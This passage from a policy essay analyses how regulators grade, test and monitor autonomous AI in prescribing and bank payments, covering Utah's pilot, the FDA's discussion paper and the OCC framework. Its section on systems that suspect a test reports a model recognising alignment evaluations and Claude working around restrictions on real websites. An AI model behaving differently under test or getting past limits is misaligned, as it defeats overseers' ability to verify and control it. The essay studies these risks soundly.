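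Licensing would also require dividing power between the federal government and the states. Bressman and his co-authors would prefer a new federal board but suggest that existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would assess systems before they reach patients, which would spare developers 50 separate applications, and state medical boards would handle discipline. Another group proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within HHS, according to Penn LDI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

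### A licence for the company

Many of the licensing bills in state legislatures instead follow a template by the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir. Under the template, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a state would license a company to provide clinical services through AI, including "fully autonomous" AI that diagnoses and prescribes without human supervision of each case.

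A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and would have to at least match human safety benchmarks. It would need malpractice insurance and a physician as medical director, and patients would have to know that an AI is treating them. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the September version gives the state 90 days to decide on an application. If it doesn't decide in time, the company automatically gets a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to support any rule that materially restricts what the AI may do.

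Because the company holds the licence, an update does not change the licensee, but the regulator still has to know whether the new version is safe. Nonalgorithmic also objects that the one physician in the arrangement is largely shielded from liability for the AI's output. The company can lose its licence, but no individual has to explain a clinical decision to a board.

The weakest part of the proposal is the automatic licence when a state misses its deadline. A deadline is a reasonable protection against officials who never decide, but missing it is not evidence that the software is safe. The proposal could instead require the state to give reasons for a delay or refund the fee.

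The Cicero Institute describes autonomous AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A state can adopt that definition for its own purposes, but it cannot exempt a product from federal device law, so a company with a state licence could still be selling an unauthorised device.

Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Physicians do have an income to protect, but this motive does not answer a specific objection such as Smith's about blood thinners and ulcers. AI companies would also gain from the bill, which caps some of the damages they might owe and directs private insurers to cover their services.

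The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "licensure" more narrowly in its October framework, where a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines it as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". Some members wanted the association to go further and submitted a resolution in March calling for model laws against using AI as a substitute prescriber and against licensing it independently (American Medical Association, 2026). A separate AMA policy, based on a proposal from Texas physicians, holds that AI tools for diagnosis and prescribing must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

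### Other states and Congress

Utah has added pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (WBAP, 2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. This goes beyond renewals, where another clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Officials have also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

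Other states have moved more slowly. Bills based on the Cicero template failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but a programme for waiving rules does not by itself let software prescribe. A separate Texas law leaves authority with the practitioner. It allows practitioners to use AI in recommending a diagnosis or treatment if they stay within the scope of their own licence and tell the patient, according to a legislative summary from the American Medical Association.

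Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. On 8 December the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions. The federation can only make recommendations, but Landi (2026) notes in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that these could significantly affect developers if state boards adopt them.

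US Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced a bill in January 2025 that would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) explains that the AI would need state authorisation and FDA approval. Utah's agreement might count as the state authorisation, but Doctronic would still need FDA approval. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

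## Grading risk by how freely a system acts and what its errors cost

A licence or device clearance is either granted or refused, but the dispute over Doctronic's pilot is largely about how much the software may do before a physician looks, and for which drugs. In the second half of 2026, a bank supervisor and a medical regulator each proposed grading AI systems by how freely they act and how much harm their errors could cause, giving little weight to how sophisticated the technology is.

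### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) gives examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The title is the agency's term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 left out, and it applies only to OCC examinations.

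The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For the most consequential uses, it suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is in effect how much power to decide and act passes from staff to the system. A tool that drafts internal memos receives almost none of that power, while the payments agent in case A receives a lot because it chooses what to look up and then locks an account or lets a payment through.

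These criteria change the ranking of the three versions of case A. Even the fixed-rules version, which SR 26-2 generally leaves out, can rank high because it locks accounts without anyone's approval.

Morrison Foerster gives harm to customers more weight than SR 26-2 does, treating it as a factor in its own right. The firm lists nine factors that a bank could consider: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of the system's permissions, and its dependence on other systems.

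*Reversibility* is how far, and how easily, someone can undo an action. The agent's two actions in case A differ sharply in reversibility, so a bank could let it freeze accounts but release only small payments, or none. Undoing an action does not always undo the harm. When the bank unfreezes the building firm's account on Monday, the workers have still gone a weekend without their wages.

The OCC groups sixteen components of risk management under six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries.

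| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
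| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

The purpose pillar is the most relevant to who authorised an action. Before deployment, a bank may record what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must review or suspend it. With such a record, the building firm's owner could at least find out whether anyone had authorised the agent to freeze a business account on a payday.

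The OCC's framework for bank examiners ends with an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Banks don't have to adopt the tiers, because the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC also does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, they would treat a wrongly frozen account as an operational or compliance problem to which AI contributed.

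The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. This was a low-risk use by the framework's own criteria, because the system only drafted text, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.

### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's centre for medical devices published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency does not intend it to propose policy changes. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the ideas for controlling products after sale may require new authority, while those for earlier stages seem to fit existing processes.

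The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the function's activity, which has four stages:

- *Non-directive information*, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- *Action-directing information*, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care
- *Action under a clinician's supervision*
- *Fully autonomous action*

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Risk increases along both axes, and the FDA would ask for more evidence as risk increases.

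In the FDA's examples, as relayed by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and advice on adjusting background insulin both rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. This makes medical sense, because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed.

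Under this grid, software that only gives advice can still rank high on consequence. In the chest pain example, a patient who is wrongly reassured stays at home with a heart attack. Patients can seldom check such advice, so the FDA suggests that functions they use directly may belong higher on the consequence axis. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these functions may need stronger controls than functions meant for clinicians.

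The FDA also anticipates ways a product could get a lower risk grade than it deserves. It would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. It would assess a conversation as it is likely to unfold, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do. The FDA counts sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, so excessive caution would not be a safe choice for developers either.

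The FDA has no separate framework for AI agents. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks some agentic systems may be devices and others fall outside device law, depending on what they do. The FDA asked commenters whether agents that are devices need additional evaluation and oversight.

### Cases A and B on both schemes

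The OCC doesn't regulate prescriptions and the FDA doesn't regulate payments, but the criteria are general enough to apply to both cases. A variant of each case helps show which features change the grade. In the variant of case A, the agent may only hold a transfer for two hours, after which an analyst must decide. In the variant of case B, the system drafts renewals of a blood thinner, and a physician approves each one before it goes to the pharmacy.

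| System | By the OCC's factors | On the FDA's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: freezes accounts, releases transfers | High: much agency transferred, and releases are hard to reverse | Fully autonomous, with moderate to severe consequences |
| Variant of A: two-hour hold | Lower: the hold is brief and an analyst makes the final decision | Fully autonomous, with mostly limited consequences |
| Case B: renews blood-pressure tablets | Fairly high: much agency transferred, but the pharmacy can cancel an uncollected order | Fully autonomous, with moderate consequences |
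| Variant of B: drafts blood-thinner renewals | Mixed: little agency transferred, but errors can cause serious bleeding | Supervised action, with severe consequences |

The schemes agree on case A. Limiting the agent to a short hold lowers its grade on both without any change to the software. Both also give credit for the physician's approval in the variant of case B.

Case B and its variant are harder to rank against each other because the blood-pressure system acts more freely, while the blood-thinner system's errors have more serious consequences. Risk rises with both factors, but that doesn't settle which system needs more evidence.

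More factors make this problem worse. If the factors were independent, one of two randomly chosen systems would score higher on both of the FDA's axes half the time, but on all nine of the OCC's factors only once in 256 comparisons (2 × ½⁹). Real factors tend to rise together, so the true figure is higher. Most comparisons would still depend on how much weight the bank gives each factor, so two careful banks could grade the same agent differently.

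The OCC's vocabulary is more useful for describing human supervision. In phase two of Utah's pilot, a physician reviews orders after they have gone out. This is arguably action under a clinician's supervision, but it would count as having a human on the loop only if the review usually happened before the patient collected the tablets.

The OCC's use of human oversight creates a problem because oversight lowers a system's grade and is also one of the controls that a high grade calls for. In case A, a bank might add an analyst who must approve every release, then decide that the agent's lower grade justifies less independent testing. If the analyst approves nearly everything without much thought, the bank has given up useful testing for a review that exists mostly in name. The bank could avoid this by first grading the agent as if nobody were reviewing it, choosing controls on that basis, and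 only then estimating the remaining risk.

### Small errors in large numbers

The FDA's consequence axis concerns an incorrect output, but a system's total harm also depends on how many incorrect outputs it produces. Roughly,

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × average harm per error.

The grid's consequence axis covers how serious each error is. Testing can estimate the error rate, but the grid does not account for the number of cases the system handles.

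Suppose the agent in case A handles 10,000 alerts a day and wrongly freezes an account in 0.5% of them. That would affect 50 customers a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each lost $40 in late fees, the total would be about $730,000 a year, although no single error would look serious. But high volume alone doesn't justify keeping human analysts. If the 63 analysts needed to handle the same alerts wrongly froze accounts in 2% of cases, they would affect 200 customers a day.

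The agent's errors may still be more dangerous because they are more alike. Sixty-three analysts make different mistakes, so if one misjudges a customer, another may not. An agent that treats customers as suspicious when they have a new phone and pay a new landlord will tend to freeze them every time, and they are likely to have just moved house.

Speed matters for a similar reason. If a faulty update on Friday evening raises the rate of wrongful freezes from 0.5% to 5%, the agent will have frozen 1,000 honest customers' accounts after two days, instead of 100. The harm depends on how bad each error is and how long the bank takes to notice. Knight Capital's trading losses built up in 45 minutes.

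According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests adjusting human involvement to a system's operating volume and mentions that speed can make violations of law harder to detect. It also wants monitoring to cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. But the nine classification factors include neither volume nor speed, so a bank that follows the list literally could give the same grade to an agent that handles ten alerts a day and one that handles 10,000.

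The FDA has a better reason to leave volume off its grid. It assesses a product before sale, when nobody knows how many people will use it, whereas a bank can count its own alerts. The agency also did not present its two axes as final. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the agency asks in the paper whether these are the right dimensions and which others it should consider. The number of patients who depend on one version of the software would be a sensible addition, at least once the product is on the market.

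### Who assigns the grade, and what follows from it

Under both schemes, the organization that wants to use or sell the system is the first to grade its risk. A bank classifies its own agent. Innolitics advises that a device maker will have to state how independently its product acts and how bad a wrong answer would be, and then defend both claims. Banks and device makers have a reason to prefer low grades, so vague criteria will tend to produce grades that are too low.

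The FDA's criteria are still vague on points that matter to developers. Covington finds that the agency does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much scrutiny systems in each region of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. A company could place a renewal system on the grid fairly accurately and still not know whether it needed a clinical trial.

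One can reply that a discussion paper is meant to leave questions open, and that individual decisions will answer some of them. This happened with earlier medical AI. The FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later, but by 2020 it had begun to accept plans in which makers describe future software changes in advance. The first applicants have to discover the standard through their own applications, which then serve as precedents for later ones.

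Even clear categories can mislead if they are too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was a sound company's debt or a slice of a complex mortgage-backed security. The differences seemed small enough to ignore, so the error persisted and grew. A "supervised" category for AI could hide similar differences if it included both a system whose supervising physician examines five renewals an hour and one whose physician clicks through 200.

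Narrower categories would hide fewer differences between systems, but they would also create more boundaries where a small change in a product greatly changes its obligations. If a bank's strict controls begin with releases of $5,000, staff may set the agent's limit at $4,990. The FDA reduces this problem by treating directiveness as a continuum and scaling the evidence it asks for, but it can't eliminate the problem because at some point it must decide whether to require a clinical study. In case A, the bank can address the problem more easily by capping the total the agent may release in a day as well as the size of each payment.

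Some physicians would object to treating full autonomy as one end of a scale. On the FDA's grid, a system that prescribes antibiotics by itself needs more evidence than one that a clinician supervises, but enough evidence could presumably justify it. That is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's policy that AI tools for prescribing must work within a physician-led team. The American College of Physicians, which asked Utah for independently validated evidence, is closer to the FDA's position. The disagreement is partly about what evidence can establish, since a trial can show how often software chooses the wrong drug but not whether a patient is entitled to have a person take responsibility for the choice.

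A more practical objection to the OCC's tiers is that a bank can ignore them without consequence. Examiners cannot enforce them, just as they cannot enforce SR 26-2. A bank could put the agent in case A in its lowest tier, and the examiner could not object to that classification alone.

The OCC's regulation on the use of guidance, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still lets examiners criticise specific practices that could weaken the bank, harm consumers or lead to violations of law, and cite guidance for examples of sound conduct. If the agent freezes accounts all weekend and nobody on duty can unfreeze them, the examiner can criticise that without mentioning tiers. The framework helps by prompting the examiner to ask about weekend cover.

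It is less certain that examiners will use this power. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

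## Testing and monitoring a system that acts

Under both grading schemes, a system that acts freely and can do serious harm needs more evidence behind it than one that drafts memos. That evidence is harder to get for an agent than for a credit-scoring model because an agent can take many routes through a case, its supplier may change it without notice, and some of its mistakes leave no trace.

### The three parts of validation

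In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two banking agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The guidance does not cover agents, but a bank that has to choose its own controls will probably start with these three parts because its validators already work with them.

*Conceptual soundness* concerns the design. Validators examine the developers' data, assumptions, judgements and tests, and document what they find. For a fraud score with 40 inputs, a validator can ask why each input belongs. The agent in case A has no fixed inputs because it may read anything in the customer's file. Its design consists of a language model, written instructions, tools and permissions. The bank can review the instructions, tools and permissions line by line, but the language model usually belongs to a supplier that won't share its code or training data.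 When a model's theory is impractical to evaluate, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using measures that help explain its outputs. Validators therefore rely mostly on how an agent behaves in tests.

*Outcomes analysis* compares outputs with what happened afterwards. This is straightforward for a fraud score, but an agent's output is an action, so the bank must first decide what counts as a mistake. Freezing an honest customer's account may have been reasonable if the payee was new and the device unfamiliar. If the bank counts every such freeze as an error, it will tune the agent to let more fraud through. A sensible validator would record both whether the transfer was fraudulent and whether a competent analyst with the same evidence would have frozen the account.

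*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The agencies mostly describe changes in the conditions around a stable model, but a supplier can also update an agent's language model overnight. One defence is to rerun a fixed set of stored cases every night, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA for medical devices in 2024. Suppose the agent gets 1% of 500 stored cases wrong, and an update raises that to 3%. If errors are independent, an alarm set to go off at ten or more errors would catch the change on the first night about 93% of the time and give a false alarm about once a month. The same alarm would almost never catch a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, which would mean 20 more mistakes a day at a bank with 10,000 daily alerts.

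### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what actually happened, but acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome needed for that comparison. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. It has no such figure for the 300 it refused, so it cannot tell from its records how many of them would have repaid. That number would be 120 if 60% of them would have defaulted, and 270 if only 10% would have.

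A bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Using a credit score only as advice partly solves this problem by accident, because loan officers sometimes overrule the score and lend to people it counted against. Those loans provide some evidence of how low scorers repay, although these borrowers may not be typical, since officers choose the applicants who look best to them. The bank loses this evidence if it decides every case by a cut-off score.

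When an automated system refuses a loan, the lender doesn't see whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender can collect some of this missing data by approving a small random share of applicants below the cut-off. It can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only the people who got such a loan.

The bank in case A could estimate its share of wrongful freezes by picking ten of each day's frozen accounts at random and having staff investigate them fully, including calling the customer on a number the bank already had. In a month it would have about 300 cases, without the expense of deliberately releasing suspicious payments that could go to thieves. The accounts have to be chosen at random rather than from complaints, because complaints come mostly from customers with the time and persistence to make them.

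### How much a clean record proves

Even errors that leave a trace may be too rare for a test to find. Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, about 18% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one error, assuming as before that errors are independent and no later step corrects them. To reduce that to 1%, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

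Showing that an error rate is low takes many cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1.2% and 250 cases, that chance is about 5%, so a reviewer who finds no errors in 250 cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%. When a review finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

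| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. If each patient has one renewal, even 250 renewals without an error would be too few to meet the requirement in the top row of the table. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the reviewers notice every error.

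After deployment, reviewers usually see only a sample of cases. If they review a random 10%, each error has a 90% chance of going unreviewed, and the chance that *k* errors all go unreviewed is 0.9ᵏ. This first falls below 10% at *k* = 22, so about 22 errors must occur before the institution has a 90% chance of having reviewed even one. With a 5% sample, the number is 45. A system that gets 0.5% of renewals wrong would make 22 errors in about 4,400 renewals.

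Reviewers can do much better by choosing some cases deliberately. Suppose automatic checks, such as one for a missing kidney test, flag 5% of renewals, and these contain half of all the errors. If physicians review all the flagged renewals and spend the other half of their time on a random sample of the rest, they have a 90% chance of reviewing at least one error after about three have occurred. They still need the random sample to find errors that the checks were not designed to catch.

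### Recent tests of clinical agents

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) tested twelve language models as agents in a simulated hospital record system. A panel of eleven physicians reviewed its 100 tasks, which were adapted from real cases in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist for advice. An agent had to find the relevant facts in the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write up its reasoning. Each task took an average of 27 tool calls.

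The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fully completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures understate what agents can do now. The scoring was also strict. Tasks had about seven checkpoints each (670 in total), and an agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. If failures were independent, an agent that passed 89% of the checkpoints would complete 46% of the tasks.

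GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three of its runs. If it had had the same 46% chance of success on every task in each run, it would have completed only about 10% of them all three times (0.46³). Instead, it tended to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks and fail repeatedly on others. A hospital could therefore find out which kinds of task an agent handles consistently and permit only those.

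The two leading models seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often they left something out, such as a dose or a plan for monitoring the patient. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in their notes but never placed it, so a physician who read only the notes would think the patient was getting the drug.

A longer chain of steps is not always less reliable, despite the 20-step calculation, because steps that look up more of the patient's record can prevent errors as well as add them. In these results, GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 29% of the tasks.

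*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent acts the same way when it repeats a task. The study used 50 of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, an older test that uses a simulated record system. Two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers each did every task five times with identical inputs at each of two randomness settings, for 1,000 runs in all.

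With the larger model at the higher randomness setting, 43 of the 50 tasks led to an order in at least one of the five runs, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks the agent placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 it recorded a different dose, test or other coded value. Lowering the randomness reduced the variation, but orders still differed in 11 of the 21 tasks that produced any. These models passed only 18% to 31% of the tasks, and the researchers do not claim that a frontier model would vary as much.

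MedAgentBench's pass-or-fail scores hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed all five times but placed different orders. The benchmark also checks an order's format without carrying the order out, and returns a success message even when the record system would have rejected it. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the record after each run.

A bank can test the agent in case A the same way, by replaying a stored alert five times and comparing the actions. If the agent freezes the $9,000 transfer in three runs and releases it in two, a validator who ran the test only once would report a pass or a failure and miss the inconsistency.

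Scores also depend on the software around the model. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* lists early results in which the best model on MedAgentBench reached 70%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a later version with new instructions, worked examples, memory and simpler tools, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 91%. The new software explains only part of the gain, because the two figures come from different models. Even so, a hospital should test the product it will use rather than rely on the score of the model inside it.

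### Systems that suspect a test

It is becoming less safe for validators to assume that a frontier model will behave in use as it did in testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but evaluators can be less certain what a good result shows.

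Agents have also gone beyond what their operators allowed. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and none of the actions took place in a bank's payment system or a hospital's pharmacy. A clean result before deployment still gives a validator weaker evidence than the table of error rates suggests, because the system may be able to tell test cases from real ones. Realistic tests reduce this problem. Limits that the agent cannot change and monitoring in real use depend less on how it behaved in testing.

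### Testing software as medicine tests clinicians

The FDA's August discussion paper describes an alternative to testing a device against one fixed task. Like the licensing proposal by Bressman and his co-authors, it borrows from the way medicine trains and certifies clinicians. A developer can't test every sentence a patient might type, just as an examiner doesn't test a physician on every case they might meet. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cites two recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" to be evaluated well under current device rules.

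A developer would start with *benchmarking*, which means running large numbers of standard tests that involve no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the developer would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The last column of the table gives examples, which are not the FDA's, of how a developer might test the renewal system in case B.

| Group | Element | A possible test for case B |
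|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | The patient mentions a swollen tongue in passing |
| Safety | Staying within scope | The patient pleads for sleeping pills as well |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty and deferring | The label and the pharmacy record show different doses |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and performance of the task | The patient is newly pregnant |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | The patient reports feeling "a bit off" |
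| Clinical proficiency | Working with quantities | A kidney result arrives in unfamiliar units |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The patient doesn't understand the word "renal" |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | The same request arrives five times in different words |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Speakers with different accents give the same history |
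| Agentic | Agentic competence | The pharmacy's system returns an error after an order |

Agentic competence applies only to systems that carry out several steps. The FDA would want to know whether the agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has failed, and checks with a person before doing something irreversible. In the pharmacy example, a bad agent might wrongly assume the order failed and send it again, leaving the patient with two supplies.

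The developer would then seek *clinical confirmation* that the product works in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five forms, which Innolitics ranks by rigour and by how far they expose patients:

- *Retrospective evaluation* runs the system on data from past patients.
- *Shadow deployment* runs it on live cases but hides its outputs from the people giving care.
- *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors who play patients.
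- *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge what the system did in real cases.
- *A prospective study* follows new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment suits agents well because the inputs are real, which also makes the test harder for the agent to detect. A bank could run the agent in case A this way for a month and compare the agent's choices with those of the bank's analysts. But because a shadow agent cannot affect anything, the bank would not learn how customers respond when the agent freezes their accounts, or how thieves change their messages once they discover what persuades it.

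The FDA has not settled what to compare a system with. When there is no single correct answer, it suggests a panel of clinicians or a median clinician's performance. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may come after a long wait or not at all. Under that comparison, a mediocre renewal system could pass in a county with no physician but fail in a city with many.

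The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for testing defined tasks rather than "competency", partly because a competency test could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. The two approaches would lead to much the same tests for the renewal system. The tests would differ more for a product that answers any medical question, since nobody can list its tasks in advance.

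FDA Law Blog raises the more basic problem that the FDA does not explain how developers should set the standards their products must meet. Under the ten elements, the developer in case B would check whether the system reacts to a swollen tongue, but the elements don't specify whether missing one in 1,000 such patients is acceptable. The acceptable miss rate determines how many cases the test needs.

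### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

Tests before sale can't settle everything, so the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at the time of sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for gradual decline.

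Innolitics, whose clients stand to gain, argues strongly for this exchange. It says that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it argues, covers the versions and patients that matter and can catch failures nobody predicted. The FDA made a similar point about conventional medical AI in an earlier request for comments, noting that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

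Sample size is another reason to accept less testing before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Few companies could afford a trial with the 30,000 error-free cases needed to rule out an error rate above 0.01%, but a popular product could handle that many cases in a few weeks. Banks can already do something similar. Under SR 26-2, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it takes account of the model's limits, for example by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

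The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. If a renewal system makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases, a 3,000-patient study would expose about 30 people to one, with researchers watching. A launch to 100,000 patients would expose about 1,000, and many of them might not know that the evidence was still incomplete. Monitoring can also miss errors that nobody is looking for. If a patient has a stroke after the system renews the wrong dose, the maker's data may never record it as an error.

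The monitoring might also not happen. In response to the earlier request, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while device companies and their lobbying groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The industry could then win easier approval without taking on the monitoring that was meant to come in exchange. It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for benchmarks, but the hospital is usually the first to learn that a patient has been harmed.

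FDA Law Blog says the agency has offered a similar exchange for other devices, accepting some uncertainty in return for monitoring, but has been reluctant to follow through in the experience of the law firm that runs the blog. Monitoring may also require new legal powers, and without them the FDA could not enforce a company's promise to monitor its device.

The exchange is easier to defend if the number of patients grows only as the evidence grows. A product might start with 1,000 patients and expand to 10,000 after its makers have reviewed the early cases. The phases of Utah's pilot are based on this idea. Errors also need to show up quickly and still be correctable, so renewing a blood-pressure tablet is a better candidate than deciding to give a clot-dissolving drug.

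The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring to make it cheaper, and how anyone would evaluate those systems. One way to evaluate them is fault injection, in which researchers put known errors into an agent's work and count how many the supervising system catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies this method to AI judges that review proposed clinical orders. The researchers used the benchmark MedAgentBench but had to add 15 tasks on replacing magnesium and potassium, because only three of the original 300 required a medication order. A high score on the original benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent can prescribe.

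### Changes approved in advance

In a *predetermined change control plan*, a device maker describes the significant software changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA accepted the first such plans several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the plan must be part of the initial application, so makers have to think about updates early.

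For the renewal system in case B, a plan might let the company add drugs of a type already on its list. The company would first run 3,000 test requests for each new drug, and would not add the drug if the system wrongly approved any of them. Adding insulin would fall outside the plan and need a new application. A plan like this works because the company knows roughly what it will change and can decide beforehand what would count as failure.

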